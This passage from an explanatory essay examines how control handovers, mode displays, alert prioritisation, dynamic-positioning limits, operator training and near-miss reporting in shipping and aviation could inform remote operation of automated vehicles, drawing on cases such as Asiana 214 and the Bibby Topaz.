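The MASS Code covers both failures. IMO wants the two control stations to synchronise all necessary information before a transfer, which would have kept the Predator's engine running. The display showing who has control should be visible both aboard and ashore, so that nobody mistakes a transfer for a breakdown.

A designer in another sector would need four things: a request that the receiving person has to accept, a check that the new controls match what the vehicle is doing, a constant display of who has control, and a single action that returns control to a known place. The last should not need anyone's agreement, because the two-person confirmation that prevents accidents in routine handovers could cause one in an emergency. The FAA's circular makes the same exception for instructors, who may take the controls and announce it.

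The timing of a control transfer also affects safety. The NTSB found that changing the controls so close to other ships had increased the risk. A remote centre could ban routine transfers in harbours and traffic lanes, and a level 3 car could avoid handing control to the driver in the middle of a bend.

### Showing what the machine is controlling

An airliner's automation can control some functions while the pilot controls others, so the crew needs to know which are automated. The **flight mode annunciator**, a strip along the top of the main flight display, shows the active modes for thrust, sideways steering and vertical path. When a mode changes, a box appears around the new mode for a few seconds. In *Recommendation 16-3*, an FAA advisory committee describes the strip as the source for "who is doing what".

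On 6 July 2013, three pilots missed a critical change on this strip as Asiana Airlines flight 214 approached San Francisco in clear weather. The Boeing 777 was too high. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains that the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because the autopilot was set to a higher altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls speed.

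At 500 feet the speed was correct but falling, with the engines still at idle. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer could. It hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

The display correctly showed HOLD, meaning that the system was leaving the thrust levers where they were, but a pilot could reasonably take it to mean that the system was holding the speed. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and the poor descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training.

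Pilots often miss mode changes. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a report in which Boeing researchers wrote that a typical airliner has about 25 of these modes and that pilots fail to detect 30 to 40% of the highlighted changes. Most missed changes do no harm because the aircraft keeps doing what the pilots expect.

Some airlines have their pilots read every mode change aloud. The advisory committee found mixed evidence for this practice. In trials, pilots were more aware of the modes, but crews tended to drop the callouts when they were busy, which is when a missed change is most dangerous. The committee suggested combining methods, such as pointing silently at expected changes and speaking about surprising ones. This seems sensible, though the committee based it on airline experience rather than a direct comparison of accident rates.

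Other sectors should copy the principle but try to avoid the 25 modes. Some driver-assistance systems stop steering in a sharp bend but keep controlling the speed, and the driver may see only a small change of icon. The car should use a sound or vibration to signal that it has stopped steering, and the display should state the driver's job, such as "you are steering". Similarly, a cockpit display could draw a green border around the airspeed only while the automation is controlling it.

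### One alert for one problem

The Predator's pilot saw several highlighted warnings in no order of importance and heard the same tone for all of them. The Qantas A330 crew received messages that never stopped. In both cases the equipment detected a problem but did little to help the crew identify it.

Ships use bridge alert management to sort alerts by urgency. An emergency alarm means immediate danger to life or to the ship. An alarm requires immediate action, a warning requires immediate attention because action may soon be necessary, and a caution only provides information. Airliners rank alerts similarly and also hold back less urgent ones during take-off, when distracting the pilot could be more dangerous than the fault.

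Chapter 13 of the MASS Code extends the scheme to remote and autonomous ships. IMO asks for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. For example, if a power fault on a crewless ship disables a radar, two cameras and a pump, the operator should get one alert about the power supply instead of a separate alert for each device.

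The alert should also go to the operator in charge of the task. Only that operator can acknowledge or silence it, although colleagues may see it on their own screens. This prevents someone from silencing an alarm because they assume another person is dealing with it. The master should receive alerts at all times.

An operator who supervises several ships from one station should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm. This is a good rule for any fleet because a shared fault can quickly use up a supervisor's time. IMO also wants an alert when a critical system is about to leave its design domain, or when a failure has removed a backup the ship isn't using yet. Both alerts would give the supervisor time before anything goes wrong.

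As with the rest of the code, it is too early to know how well the chapter works. If the software wrongly groups a fire alarm with the symptoms of a power fault, the operator may never see it. A designer copying the scheme therefore needs reliable information about which faults cause which symptoms, and should leave any doubtful alerts ungrouped. The *McCain* is a reminder to count false alarms as well, since a crew that gets too many will look for a way to switch the system off.

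### Agreeing on the limits before work starts

Drilling ships and diving support vessels often have to stay within a few metres of one spot, in water too deep or crowded for anchors. They use **dynamic positioning**, in which computers compare the vessel's position with the target and run its thrusters to correct any difference. An operator supervises from the bridge. If the vessel moves off target, it can damage a well or drag divers off the seabed, so a late takeover by the operator may be useless.

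The industry deals with this by deciding in advance which failures a vessel must survive. IMO guidelines from 1994, revised in 2017, set out three classes of equipment:

| Class | What the vessel should withstand without losing position |
|---|---|
| **1** | No guarantee; a single fault may be enough |
| **2** | Any single fault in an active component, such as a generator, thruster or switchboard |
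| **3** | The same, plus the loss of any one compartment to fire or flooding |

Class 3 is expensive because the duplicate equipment has to be in separate compartments, with a backup control station in case the main one burns.

Spare equipment protects a vessel only if the vessel doesn't already need it to hold its position, so the computers on class 2 and 3 vessels run a **consequence analysis**. At short intervals, this program calculates whether the vessel would still hold its position after the worst single failure in its design. Suppose a vessel has four thrusters that can each push with a force of 50 tonnes, and two switchboards that each power two thrusters. If wind and current push with 80 tonnes, the vessel can lose one switchboard and still hold its position with the remaining 100 tonnes. If the wind rises and the push reaches 110 tonnes, the program raises an alarm. The vessel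 is still holding its position easily with 200 tonnes available, but it would drift if a switchboard failed.

Before each job, the vessel's crew, its owner and the client agree on a colour-coded table of limits, known as activity-specific operating guidelines. This is a simplified one for a diving job, with invented figures:

| | Green: work normally | Blue: reassess the risk | Yellow: bring the divers back to the bell | Red: recover the divers at once |
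|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thrust after the worst failure** | Ample | Just enough | Not enough | Vessel already losing position |
| **Independent position sensors** | Three | Two | One | None |
| **Distance from target** | Under 2 metres | 2 to 3 metres | 3 to 5 metres | Over 5 metres |

The table protects the operator's judgment from commercial pressure. Stopping a drilling ship can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, and an operator who has to argue for it in the middle of the night may wait too long. The table settles that argument in advance, so the operator only has to read off the colour.

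The method can't cope with failures that its designers missed. In September 2012, the *Bibby Topaz*, a class 2 diving support vessel, lost its automatic positioning in the North Sea because of a fault in the computer network that its duplicate computers and thrusters shared. The ship drifted and snapped the line that supplied a diver, Chris Lemons, with gas and heat. He had only a few minutes of reserve gas, and his colleagues took more than half an hour to reach him, but he survived.

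Industry bodies collect reports of lost position, but companies contribute voluntarily, so the reports can't establish how much the table or the consequence analysis has reduced accidents. The reasoning behind them is still strong, and other sectors could apply it at little cost. A level 3 car could keep checking whether it would be able to stop safely if its driver didn't respond, and ask the driver to take over before it enters a long tunnel with no hard shoulder. A robotaxi company could agree to send out no more cars when the number of free remote agents falls below a set minimum. To copy the practice, a company must know its worst likely failure, have a safe fallback, and let a junior operator stop the work without asking permission.

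### Keeping the backup skilled

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't use, and airline pilots have few chances to fly by hand. The FAA estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a US government audit. The first recommendation in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, an FAA working group's report, is that pilots should get opportunities to practise manual flying, training and checks should cover it, and airline policy should support it.

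Pilots who rely on automation may lose the thinking skills needed for flying faster than they lose manual control skills. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, progressively switching off the automation. Most could still control the aircraft well, even those who rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Turning off the autopilot on a clear day practises manual control but does little to maintain these other skills. The study was small and had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, but its result is consistent with the crash of Air France 447, whose crew took the controls at once but never understood the stall.

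Regular simulator checks, usually every six months for airline pilots, can also exercise pilots' thinking, but pilots often know which failures are coming. In a 2018 experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained ten pilots on predictable versions of a problem and ten others on varied, unpredictable ones. The pilots with unpredictable training did better in a later test that included a surprise. This suggests that the order and timing of simulated failures should be planned as carefully as the failures themselves.

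Crews also practise working together. **Crew resource management** trains them to share what they know, divide the work and speak up when a senior colleague is making a mistake. It grew out of accidents such as United Airlines flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978, killing ten people. The captain was concentrating on a landing-gear problem, and other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not warn him forcefully enough. Ships' officers now have a similar course. The *McCain* collision illustrates the need for it, because nobody on the bridge was checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders.

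Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed evaluations of this training in 2001 and 2006. Trainees generally liked it and had better attitudes afterward, and many behaved better in simulators. Its effect on accidents was unclear and may always remain so, because accidents are rare and airlines introduced other improvements over the same years. The training is probably still worth having, since so many accidents involve someone who knew something and didn't manage to communicate it.

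Remote centres could adopt most of this. They have professional staff who work in teams, and they can mix simulated cases into the ordinary queue, much as airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. They would need to pay for training hours and be willing to remove people who fail.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

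The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the contents. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. Britain has a similar programme, CHIRP, for aviation and shipping.

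Near misses matter because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. The NTSB notes that in July 2004 the engine of a Coast Guard aircraft very similar to the Predator B stopped after a change of control between consoles cut off the fuel, but the crew restarted it. When a Predator B crashed near Nogales in 2006, the lever on its control console still had two functions. Reporting near misses therefore does little to prevent accidents unless somebody has the authority and money to change the design.

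The US Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes another case, in which a helmsman who had just come on watch assumed that the ship was on autopilot when it was in hand steering. The ship wandered about 40 degrees off its track, towards a tug and its tow. The navigator noticed when the tug was about 1,400 yards away, and they passed about 800 yards apart. The incident involved both a bad handover and a mode error, but no accident register would include it.

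Aviation and shipping also rely on independent investigation. Under ICAO's rules, investigators look for causes to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the *McCain* case, investigators looked beyond the sailor who touched the wrong part of a screen to the screen's design, the missing instructions, and crew members' lack of sleep. Investigators also need data. The IMO code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the ship, the remote operators and the software each did, but lets owners delete them after 30 days. That is a short time in which to discover a near miss that nobody noticed when it happened.

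Reporting rules for road vehicles focus on crashes. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. The order has produced far more public information than was available before, and it is compulsory, unlike most near-miss reporting in aviation. But it does not cover a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

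Near misses are in some ways easier to report for cars than they were for aircraft in 1976, because cars can automatically record hard braking, late takeovers and rejected remote advice. The car industry lacks an independent body that companies trust with the data, and a promise that honest reports won't be used as evidence for fines. Regulators would still need the power to recall dangerous vehicles, so the protection should cover the report but not the defect it describes. Since companies would differ in what they recorded, the reports would help identify problems but would be a poor basis for ranking companies.

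### What does not carry over

Much of this depends on professional operators. OMS Group employs certified master mariners to supervise the uncrewed survey vessels it runs from Singapore, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*. Professional operators can learn a spoken handover, practise failures twice a year and lose their jobs if they ignore a checklist. Private drivers do none of this, so although a carmaker can monitor whether they are watching the road, it has to build the rest of the procedure into the car. The car should refuse an unsafe handover without relying on the driver to know why.

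There are also fewer ships and aircraft than cars, so each operation and accident can get more attention. A diving vessel's crew can draw up a table of limits for one job at one site, and investigators can spend a year or more on one airline accident. American police record about six million road crashes a year, so most will only be logged in a database. A robotaxi company could still write limits for each city, because it controls its whole fleet and knows where the cars go. A maker of private cars would have to set cruder limits that work for every owner on every permitted road.

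Road traffic is also less uniform than air traffic. A TCAS instruction can take precedence over a controller's partly because nearly all airliners carry compatible equipment, whereas cars share the road with cyclists and old vans that have no such equipment.

Redundancy is the hardest of these practices to transfer to road vehicles. On a ship with two switchboards, a consequence analysis can warn when the ship could not tolerate another failure. In a car with a single steering motor, the same analysis would give that warning constantly. Unless the manufacturer adds a second motor, the driver has to keep monitoring the car.
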